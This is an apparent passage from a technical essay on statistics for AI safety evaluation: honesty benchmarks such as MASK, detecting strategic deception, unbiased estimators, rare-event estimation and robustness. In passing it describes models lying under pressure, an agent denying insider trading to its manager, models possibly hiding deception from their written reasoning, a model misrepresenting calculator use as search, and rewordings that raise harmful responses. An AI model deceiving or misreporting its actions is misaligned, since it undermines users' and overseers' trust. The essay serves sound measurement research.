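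They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any of the runs. If the model lies with probability $p$ on each run, the example counts as a lie with probability $1 - (1-p)^{10}$, a polynomial of degree 10 even before we count the neutral answers. Under this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. It would have risen to about 95% if the model had been equally likely to lie on every example, so its lies must be concentrated on particular prompts. Unlike the single-run rate averaged over many runs, the ten-run measure can't distinguish a model that lies once in ten runs from one that lies every time.

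Newer models score much higher. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 96.3%, slightly above the top score of 96.1% on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4% in 2026, Opus 4.6 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. But Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system-prompt instructions to assert things it knows are false.

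The top model's score of 96% counts evasive and no-belief results as well as honest ones. Scale Labs puts the share of evasive and no-belief results at about 25–35% across models. If that also holds for the top model, only 61–71% of its results are honest. The blog post *Smarter models lie less* criticizes the leaderboard for this reason and prefers reporting the share of honest answers.

### Do outputs determine whether a model is lying?

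So far we have assumed that a model's neutral answers reveal what it believes when it is under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that we have no examples we can confidently label as strategic deception, because labeling one requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

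One difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief. In that case "I am Qwen" is an honest statement, although it contradicts what Gemini says without the prompt, and $b$ measures a belief the model no longer has when it produces $s$. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding pressure prompts that present new evidence.

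Role-play is another problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards documents under the White House and has to answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short scene that described the agent's posture and gaze and had him assure the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this as a lie, but a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

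Ren and colleagues do have some evidence that GPT-4o could tell when its statements were false. After it answered, they asked whether it had lied, using a question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. Its reports matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive, because an actor would also admit afterward that the lines weren't true.

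Even a false statement made outside role-play may not be strategic. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behavior depends on what the other party believes, because a reflex, unlike a bluff, continues even when it clearly won't work.

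That makes strategic deception a property of a model's outputs on many related prompts, including prompts that nobody has run. Whether even all of those outputs would be enough to identify strategic deception depends on what a belief is. Thormann (2026) notes in *Defining Strategic Deception* that philosophers disagree about this even for humans. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do. On this view, behavior is evidence of belief but may not single out one belief. A person who says "I left my keycard at home" may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe.

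On a rival view, a belief requires an internal structure that represents it, so outputs alone could never be enough to determine whether a model is honest. Smith and colleagues imagine a table that stores a language model's responses to a large set of prompts. The table and the model have the same outputs on those prompts, so every functional of the outputs, linear or not, has the same value for both. But on this view, if only the model has internal representations, the table cannot lie even though the model can.

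### Other evidence of belief

Some of these difficulties are smaller when a single transcript contains evidence of both the belief and the statement. A model may write in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user. An agent may trade on inside information and then deny it to its manager, as in a simulated test that several deception studies have used. A judge who reads the whole transcript can give it a fixed score without a second conversation, so the rate of such cases is an expected score.

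Labels based on written reasoning miss any deception the model doesn't write down, and Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may learn to leave it out of their written reasoning. The trading test also still has the problem of role-play, because it gives the model a character to play.

Another option is to ignore intent and look only for statements the model believes to be false. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures deception as the rate at which the model lies on MASK. MASK doesn't check intent in each response because its scenarios are meant to build in the intent to mislead. But this approach still requires knowing what the model believes, and it misses a model that says whatever the user wants to hear without tracking whether it is true.

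A third approach reads the belief from the model's internal activations, usually with a probe, a classifier trained on those activations. If this worked, the mathematics would be much simpler, because the activations at the end of a fixed prompt don't vary between samples. The probe would give one belief for that prompt, so the rate at which responses contradict that belief would be linear in the output distribution. But an intervention inside the model could change both the belief and the response, and the measure of its effect would then no longer be linear.

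In *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) suggest that beliefs and intentions may have no internal direction for a probe to find, unlike refusal, which has a direction that roughly corresponds to "the model has decided to refuse". For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves can pick the better of two moves without storing the fact that it is better in any single variable, because that information is in the search as a whole.

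A commenter replied that researchers have already found useful internal representations of some such states, and can make progress on particular ones without a general theory. Smith agreed that this may sometimes work, but objected to assuming that it always will. He also conceded that a supervised probe might not need to solve the problem, since it only has to predict a label. But someone must first decide which training examples are lies, normally based on behavior. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* likewise argues that internal evidence alone can't establish what a model believes.

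Adding certain directions to a model's activations can change its honesty score. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) computed the difference between a model's activations on honest and dishonest prompts and added the resulting directions at many layers, most strongly in the middle ones. Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score on MASK rose from 20.8% to 38.0%, and six of the seven models tested scored higher than they did with no steering or with steering at a single layer. These scores appear to be shares of honest answers, since Ren and colleagues measured that share at 18.8% for the same Llama model. The gain could therefore come from fewer evasions or more stable neutral answers as well as from fewer lies. It also doesn't show that the directions represent the model's beliefs, because a direction can make a model report its beliefs more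 often without representing them.

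## Which safety properties are not averages over responses, and how many samples do they need?

Many safety properties are nonlinear functions of the output distribution, including the ratios and minimums in tests of sycophancy and the contradiction rates in tests of honesty. Nonlinearity affects how many responses a researcher has to collect. The number needed to estimate an average score hardly depends on how many different responses the model could give, but the number needed to estimate entropy does. For several other nonlinear properties, no number of responses gives an estimate that is right on average.

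### What one average can measure

If a judge can score a behavior in a single response, the behavior has an expected score. The same goes for a run of an agent, because the whole run counts as one long response. Suppose the judge gives each response 0 or 1 and the true rate is $p$. The observed rate in $n$ independent samples is unbiased, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

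$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 10%, 900 samples give a standard error of 1 percentage point, and 3,600 samples give half a point.

The formula understates the standard error if the samples aren't independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual error bars are also unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if there are no failures in 100 responses, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance of producing that result.

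*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses averages to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, has the new model rewrite the last response, and counts how often graders find each kind of misbehavior. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

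*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, while the real rate was 35.2. The paper attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. More samples from the simulation wouldn't have helped, because a sample average is unbiased only for the distribution the samples come from.

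### Properties that fail the mixture test

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The usual formula puts answers into groups with similar confidence and computes

$$\sum_b w_b \,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $w_b$ is the share of answers in group $b$. Without the absolute value, each term would be an expected score. With it, the formula fails the mixture test. Suppose two models always say they are 70% confident, but one is right 50% of the time and the other 90%. Each has a calibration error of 0.2. An even mixture of them is right 70% of the time, so its error is 0.

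Diversity is not an average over responses, because a mixture can be more varied than either of its parts. Entropy, $-\sum_y P(y) \log P(y)$, therefore fails the mixture test. The expected number of distinct answers in $k$ responses, $\sum_y \big(1 - (1 - P(y))^k\big)$, also fails, although it is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the probabilities.

The worst-case failure rate over prompts is $\max_x r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the failure rate on prompt $x$. If one model always fails on prompt A and never on B, and another does the reverse, both have a worst case of 100%. Their even mixture fails half the time on each prompt, so its worst case is 50%.

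Hidden capability also involves a maximum. A model may do badly on a dangerous task when asked plainly but well when asked in some other way. If $a_0$ is its success rate on the plain request and $a_m$ its rate with method $m$, the hidden capability is

$$\max_m a_m - a_0$$

Suppose two models each succeed 20% of the time when asked plainly. One rises to 80% when the prompt includes a worked example, the other when told to write computer code, and neither improves with the other's method. Each model therefore has 60 points of hidden capability. An equal mixture of the two succeeds 50% of the time with either method, so it has only 30 points of hidden capability.

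Quantiles and tail averages describe a model's worst responses. Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 10. One model always scores 0, and a second scores 10 in 1.5% of its responses and 0 in the rest. Their 99th percentiles are 0 and 10, so a linear measure would give 5 for an equal mixture of the two. But only 0.75% of the mixture's responses score 10, so its 99th percentile is 0. The average over the worst 1% of responses is also 0 for the first model and 10 for the second, but it is 7.5 for the mixture. Both measures are nonlinear because the cutoff for the worst 1% depends on the distribution. The share of responses above a fixed cutoff, such as 8, is linear because it is an expected score.

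Behavior under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit, changes in jumps. Suppose one model refuses with 60% probability and another with 30%, and the first token determines whether a model refuses. Under greedy decoding, the first model always refuses and the second always complies. Their even mixture refuses with 45% probability, so it always complies under greedy decoding.

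Greedy decoding also misses failures that are unlikely in any one sampled response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small chat models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

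### Which properties have an unbiased estimate?

*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) states Halmos's theorem on unbiased estimates for the case of finitely many outcomes. A functional has an unbiased estimator from $n$ samples if and only if it is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the outcome probabilities.

One direction takes a single line to prove. An estimator is a rule $T$ that gives a number for every possible sequence of $n$ responses. Its expected value is

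$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{y_1, \dots, y_n} T(y_1, \dots, y_n)\, P(y_1) \cdots P(y_n)$$

The expected value of any estimate computed from $n$ independent responses is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the response probabilities. So no such estimate can be unbiased for a property that isn't a polynomial of this kind.

Conversely, every polynomial in the response probabilities has an unbiased estimate. Each term is a constant times a product such as $P(a)P(b)$, which is the probability that the first response is $a$ and the second is $b$. A rule that gives the constant when this happens and 0 otherwise is an unbiased estimate of that term, and adding these rules together gives an unbiased estimate of the whole polynomial. Halmos also proved that the unbiased estimate with the least variance treats all samples symmetrically, so averaging over every pair of responses is better than using only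 the first two.

| Property | Fewest responses per prompt for an unbiased estimate |
|---|---|
| Rate of a judged behavior | 1 |
| How often two answers contradict each other | 2 |
| Chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts | $k$ |
| Entropy, calibration error, worst case over prompts, hidden capability, quantiles, tail averages, greedy behavior | no number is enough |

If a model answers *No* seven times and *Yes* three times, 21 of the 45 pairs of answers conflict, so the unbiased estimate of its contradiction rate is 0.47. The plug-in estimate uses the observed frequencies instead, giving 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With ten samples, it is on average 10% too low because it also compares each answer with itself.

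The unbiased estimate of the probability of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is the share of all groups of $k$ sampled responses that contain a failure. If one of ten responses is a failure, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate for $k = 5$ is 0.5. This method needs at least $k$ samples. Because the same limit applies to success rates, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them directly only up to the number of attempts its sampling budget allows and extrapolates beyond that.

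The properties in the last row aren't polynomials. Quantiles and greedy behavior jump, absolute values and maximums have kinks, and the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Researchers can still estimate these properties, but the estimates are biased. More samples per prompt usually reduce the bias, while averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability on every prompt, so its entropy is always 0.69. With two responses per prompt, the plug-in estimate is 0 when they agree and 0.69 when they differ, so it averages about 0.35 even over a million prompts. Two responses per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the contradiction rate, so they are enough if there are many prompts.

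Estimates of calibration error are biased upward. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains that observed accuracy and confidence always differ somewhat in a finite sample, and the absolute value counts every difference as an error. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers with 70% confidence has an average measured error of about 3.7 percentage points. The bias can differ between models, so it can also distort comparisons.

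Squaring the gap instead of taking its absolute value makes an unbiased estimate possible. For a model that always states 70% confidence, the squared gap is a polynomial of degree 2, so two answers are enough. If each answer $x$ is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the product $(x_1 - 0.7)(x_2 - 0.7)$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared gap. The estimate is −0.21 when one answer is right and the other wrong, even though the squared gap itself can't be negative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that bias-corrected calibration measures can take small negative values, and recommends them for testing whether a model is calibrated because the plug-in estimate rejects well-calibrated models too often.

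Maximums are biased upward for a similar reason. If 100 prompts each have a true failure rate of 10% and a researcher samples 20 responses to each, the highest observed rate will be about 30% on average. The same bias can make a model seem to have a hidden capability that it lacks. If a model's true success rate is 50% however it is asked, and a researcher tries five other methods on 100 fresh questions each, the best method will beat the plain request by about 6 points on average. To avoid this, the researcher can pick the best method on one set of questions and measure its success rate on another. The second measurement is an ordinary average, but it can't reveal a method that nobody tried, however many responses the researcher collects.

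### Entropy and free text

How many samples does entropy need? Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, answered this for a distribution over $S$ outcomes, up to constant factors. In the worst case, the best possible estimator and the plug-in estimate have these mean squared errors:

$$\text{best: } \left(\frac{S}{n \log S}\right)^2 + \frac{(\log S)^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{plug-in: } \left(\frac{S}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{(\log S)^2}{n}$$

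The first term in each is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The best estimator therefore needs about $S / \log S$ samples to be useful, while the plug-in estimate needs about $S$.

The plug-in estimate is too low because a small sample misses rare outcomes. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the true entropy is 6.91, but ten samples can't give a plug-in estimate above $\log 10 = 2.30$. Wu and Yang's estimator reduces the bias by replacing entropy with a close polynomial approximation. By Halmos's theorem, the polynomial has an unbiased estimate, so the only bias left is the approximation error. A higher degree reduces that error but increases the variance, so Wu and Yang choose the degree to balance the two.

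Free text has too many outcomes for either method. There are about $10^{54}$ possible ten-token responses, so even $S / \log S$ is about $10^{52}$. These are worst-case figures. A model that nearly always gives one of a few responses is much easier to measure, but a researcher who sees only samples can't be sure the model is like that.

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can avoid the problem. Entropy is the average of $-\log P(y)$, so the researcher can sample responses and average their negative log-probabilities. This estimate is unbiased even with one response. It doesn't contradict Halmos's theorem, which assumes that the samples are the only information.

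A model can say the same thing in many ways, so the entropy of exact wordings rarely matters for safety. Semantic entropy groups responses by meaning and measures how spread out the meanings are. Grouping makes $S$ much smaller, but the probability of a meaning is a sum over all its wordings, so we can't read it directly from the model.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the plug-in estimate of semantic entropy is too low on average at the usual sample size of ten responses. They calculated that ten responses are likely to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four meanings and the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on.

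Their correction starts from a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings appear only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. Suppose ten responses contain five meanings and three of these appear once. The method estimates that the sample covers 1 − 3/10 = 70% of the meanings, so there are about 5/0.7 = 7 in total. If all ten responses had different meanings, the estimated coverage would be zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, so McCabe and colleagues combined it with an estimate based on how similar the responses are.

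The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest reduction was from 2.04 to 0.73, for Mistral 7B on biomedical questions. These errors are relative to an estimate based on 100 responses and the model's probabilities, because the true entropy is unknown.

### Rare behavior

If each use of a model has an independent probability $p$ of causing some harmful event, the chance of at least one event in $n$ uses is

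$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and a million uses, this is 0.63. The expected number of events is 1, but some deployments have several and 37% have none. (A footnote in Angell and colleagues treats $np$ as an approximation to this chance, but that works only when $np$ is well below 1.)

The chance of at least one event in $n$ uses, $1-(1-p)^n$, is a polynomial of degree $n$ in the per-use probability $p$, so an unbiased estimate requires as many test responses as there will be uses. A researcher can instead estimate $p$ and put it into the formula, but this is also difficult when $p$ is small. In 100,000 test responses, an event with $p = 10^{-6}$ has a 90% chance of never appearing. A researcher who sees no events can rule out rates above about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence, but that rate would still mean 30 events in a million uses. Estimating $p$ with a standard error of 10%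 of its value takes about $100/p$ samples, or 100 million for $p = 10^{-6}$.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The researcher samples from a different distribution $Q$, under which the event is more common, and weights each response by how much less likely it is under the real distribution $P$:

$$\sum_y P(y)\, s(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\, \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\, s(y)$$

The right-hand side is an expected score under $Q$, so an ordinary average over samples from $Q$ estimates it without bias. Suppose harmful responses have a total probability of $10^{-4}$ under $P$ and 10% under $Q$, and each has the same weight, 0.001. With 500 samples from $Q$, the standard error is 13% of the true value. With 500 samples from $P$, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

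In practice the weights vary. If half of the harmful probability under $P$ comes from responses that $Q$ almost never produces, most estimates will be about half the true rate. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but only because a few estimates are far too high.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token having the highest logit after a random prompt, such as a string of English words. For each model and each of eight kinds of prompt, they chose 256 tokens for which this event has a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They measured the true probabilities with $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts, then allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model.

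Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts. One sampled a token more often the larger its average linear effect on the target logit. The other took a random walk toward prompts with a high target logit, so it could find tokens that affect the logit only in combination. The linear method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because linear functions approximate larger models less well.

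Another method used ordinary prompts instead of searching for ones that trigger the event. It took the model's last internal state on each prompt, split it into a part along one direction and a remainder, and combined every such part with every remainder. This turned $n$ real states into $n^2$ synthetic ones. The method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in it because some probabilities are easy to estimate even when examples are almost impossible to find. For instance, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody can find a prompt that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

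*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches to this problem. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt, so its estimate is zero. The recombination method assumes that the two parts of the state are independent, so its estimates tend to be too high. The paper's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, and a 10% chance is easy to estimate.

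In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 12 models using only prompts and responses. They started with random artificial prompts, kept those that produced the longest or most repetitive responses, varied them, and repeated the process. As few as 200 responses were enough for an estimate. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts, so they don't measure how often real users would see the behavior.

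Sampling more often from inputs where a model tends to fail can also make estimates more precise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) measured error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Plain sampling would need 10 million to 100 million responses for the same precision.

Other work studies rare responses to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues created $Q$ by steering the model away from refusal, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples. They also used this method to measure sycophancy and hallucination, and it helped more with sycophancy because sycophancy was rarer. Steering requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes also affect the estimate.

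Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a differentiable substitute for the event so that they needed no examples of it. They limited how far the copy could move from the original to keep the weights stable. For events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth. These figures are for whether certain tokens appear in a response, which is easier to check than whether the response is harmful.

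Two methods don't require a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics that repeatedly modify a response, but in Yang and colleagues' comparison this approach found no events rarer than about $10^{-5}$. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model, uses its internal states to estimate which partly written responses are most likely to lead to the event, and devotes more of the sampling to continuing those.

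### Forecasting from a small test

Even a precise estimate for each tested prompt doesn't cover the prompts that users will send later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from a large number of future queries using a much smaller test. They gave each query $x_i$ an elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that one response to it shows the behavior. Two of the quantities they forecast are

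$$\text{worst-query risk} = \max_i p_i, \qquad \text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one event when the model answers every query once. It can be high even if the chance $p_i$ of an event on each query is low.

The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, $-\log p$ shrinks by a roughly constant factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. For example, suppose $p$ is about 0.001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions of a third give forecasts of 0.05 for 10,000 queries and 0.13 for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

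The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities, not just the highest, were too low 72% of the time.

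Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because it can be computed from a model's log-probabilities without sampling. A model can express the same information in other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on complete responses, and used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded queries to accurately predict the chance that the riskiest of the remaining queries would exceed a given probability of producing a harmful response.

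Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Users trying to cause harm may instead adapt their wording to the model, and small changes can have a large effect. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

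## How sensitive is each kind of measure to a few unusual outputs?

If one response in a thousand changes, an average of scores between 0 and 1 moves by at most 0.001. The same change can move a logit difference by several units when one of the two tokens being compared is rare. Robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong, explains this contrast and gives ways to measure it.

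### Contamination, influence and breakdown

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of bad data that is still standard. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, write it as a mixture in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from another distribution $Q$:

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

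Here $P$ is the distribution we want to study, and $Q$ can be any distribution. For a language model, we can imagine that an unknown second model answers one request in a thousand.

The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced, describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. Suppose the second model always gives the response $y$, and write $\delta_y$ for its distribution. The influence of $y$ on a functional $T$ is

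$$\mathrm{IF}(y) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\delta_y\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon}$$

The influence of a response $y$ on $T$ is the rate at which $T$ changes when a little probability moves to $y$ from all responses in proportion to their probabilities. Training-data influence is a different quantity that varies the weight of a training example instead of the probability of an output. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute influence of any single response. *On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018) attributes this idea to Hampel too.

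The influence function describes only the effect of very small amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) defines it for a sample as the smallest share of observations that must be replaced to move the estimate without limit. Replacing one observation can do this to an average, but a median requires replacing half of them. Estimators can have the same influence function but very different robustness, according to earlier work cited in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026).

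### Average scores

An expected score is linear in the output distribution, so we can compute its response to contamination exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\varepsilon}[s] - \mathbb{E}_P[s] = \varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[s] - \mathbb{E}_P[s]\big)$$

If $Q$ always gives the response $y$, dividing the change in the measure by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $y$, $s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s]$. A response has a large influence only if its score is far from the average.

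When all scores lie between 0 and 1, the two expectations on the right differ by at most 1. Contamination of $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the expected score by at most $\varepsilon$, however large $\varepsilon$ is. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests. If a second model that always refuses handles 1% of the requests instead, the refusal rate rises to 10.9%. The second model would have to handle about 44% of requests to raise the rate to 50%.

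If a score has no upper limit, a single unusual output can raise its average by any amount. Suppose a researcher counts the files that an agent deletes without permission. In 999 of 1,000 runs it deletes none, and in the other it deletes a million. The average is 1,000 files per run, and it would be 2,000 if the agent had deleted two million files in that one run. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) explains that the gross-error sensitivity is infinite unless the influence function is bounded.

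Clipping the score limits how much one unusual run can change the average. If every run that deletes more than ten files scores 10, one run in 1,000 can change the average by at most 0.01. Each run still has a fixed score, so the average is still linear in the output distribution.

The median is more robust but nonlinear. It is zero in this example, and it would still be zero if the agent deleted files in 49% of runs, so it is a poor measure of behavior that is dangerous even when uncommon. It also tends to be less precise. For normally distributed scores, the median needs about 57% more samples than the average for the same precision. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a compromise called the Huber estimator, in which an observation's influence on the estimate grows with its distance from the center, but only up to a limit.

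### Nonlinear measures of the output distribution

Many nonlinear measures are also bounded, but a small amount of contamination can change them by much more than $\varepsilon$. The next table shows the effect of replacing 1% of a model's output.

| Measure | Before | What the contamination adds | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 10% | refusals | 10.9% |
| How often two answers contradict each other | 0% | a conflicting answer | 2.0% |
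| Chance of at least one failure in ten attempts | 0% | failures | 9.6% |
| Caving rate, if 10% of conversations start correct | 90% | conversations that start correct and stay correct | 82% |
| 99th percentile of a harm score, if 0.5% of responses score 10 and the rest 0 | 0 | responses that score 10 | 10 |

The measures in the second and third rows are polynomial functionals, which score $k$ responses together. The probability that at least one of those responses comes from the contamination is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, contamination can't change the measure by more than this probability. The limit is about $k\varepsilon$ when $k\varepsilon$ is small, but it approaches 1 as $k$ grows. For example, contaminating one response in a million can raise the chance of at least one harmful event in a million uses from 0 to 63%.

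A ratio becomes sensitive when its denominator is small. The denominator of the caving rate is $B$, the share of conversations in which the model's first answer is correct. If the rate is $R$, one of these conversations has influence $(1-R)/B$ when the model caves and $-R/B$ when it doesn't. With $R = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$, a conversation in which the model keeps its correct answer has an influence of −9.

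The percentile can jump across its whole range because the contamination raises the share of high scores above the 1% cutoff. If that share had started at 0.99%, contamination of about 0.01% would have had the same effect.

### Log odds

The log odds of two tokens, $\log(p_a/p_b)$, are equal to the difference between their logits. To find the influence function, suppose the contamination always produces token $a$. The probability of $a$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)p_a + \varepsilon$ and that of $b$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)p_b$, so the log odds change by

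$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_a}\right)$$

For very small $\varepsilon$, this is approximately $\varepsilon/p_a$, so the influence of $a$ is $1/p_a$. By the same argument, the influence of $b$ is $-1/p_b$. Any other token has zero influence because it shrinks both probabilities by the same factor. The gross-error sensitivity is therefore $1/\min(p_a, p_b)$.

Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with *Sure* with probability $p_a = 0.0001$ and *I* with probability $p_b = 0.5$. The log odds of *Sure* against *I* are −8.5. If *Sure* replaces a random fraction $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of the outputs, the log odds rise by 2.4 to −6.1, while the probability of *Sure* rises by only 0.001. If *I* replaces the same fraction instead, the log odds fall by only 0.002.

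The influence function overestimates the change. The influence of *Sure* is 10,000, which predicts a rise of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, but the actual rise is 2.4. The prediction is too high because contamination of 0.1% is ten times the token's original probability, and the slope of the logarithm falls quickly as that probability grows.

Mixing in another distribution can't make these log odds infinite, because each token keeps at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its original probability. Estimates of the log odds from sampled responses are less robust. In 10,000 samples, *Sure* appears about once on average. If it appears exactly once, replacing that response makes the estimate minus infinity, so the breakdown point is 1 in 10,000. There is also a 37% chance that *Sure* doesn't appear at all, in which case the estimate is minus infinity before any response is replaced.

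Sampling error is large for the same reason. With many samples, the variance of an estimate is roughly the average squared influence divided by the number of samples $n$. For the log odds, this is $(1/p_a + 1/p_b)/n$, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 in the example would take about a million samples. A researcher who can read the logits can calculate the log odds from them without sampling.

The two kinds of linear measure therefore have opposite weaknesses. A logit difference suits attribution, but a component that adds 2.4 to it can look important while changing only one response in a thousand. An expected score on a scale from 0 to 1 reflects how often the behavior occurs, so it barely changes in the same case, even though *Sure* has become 11 times as likely.

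### Where contamination comes from

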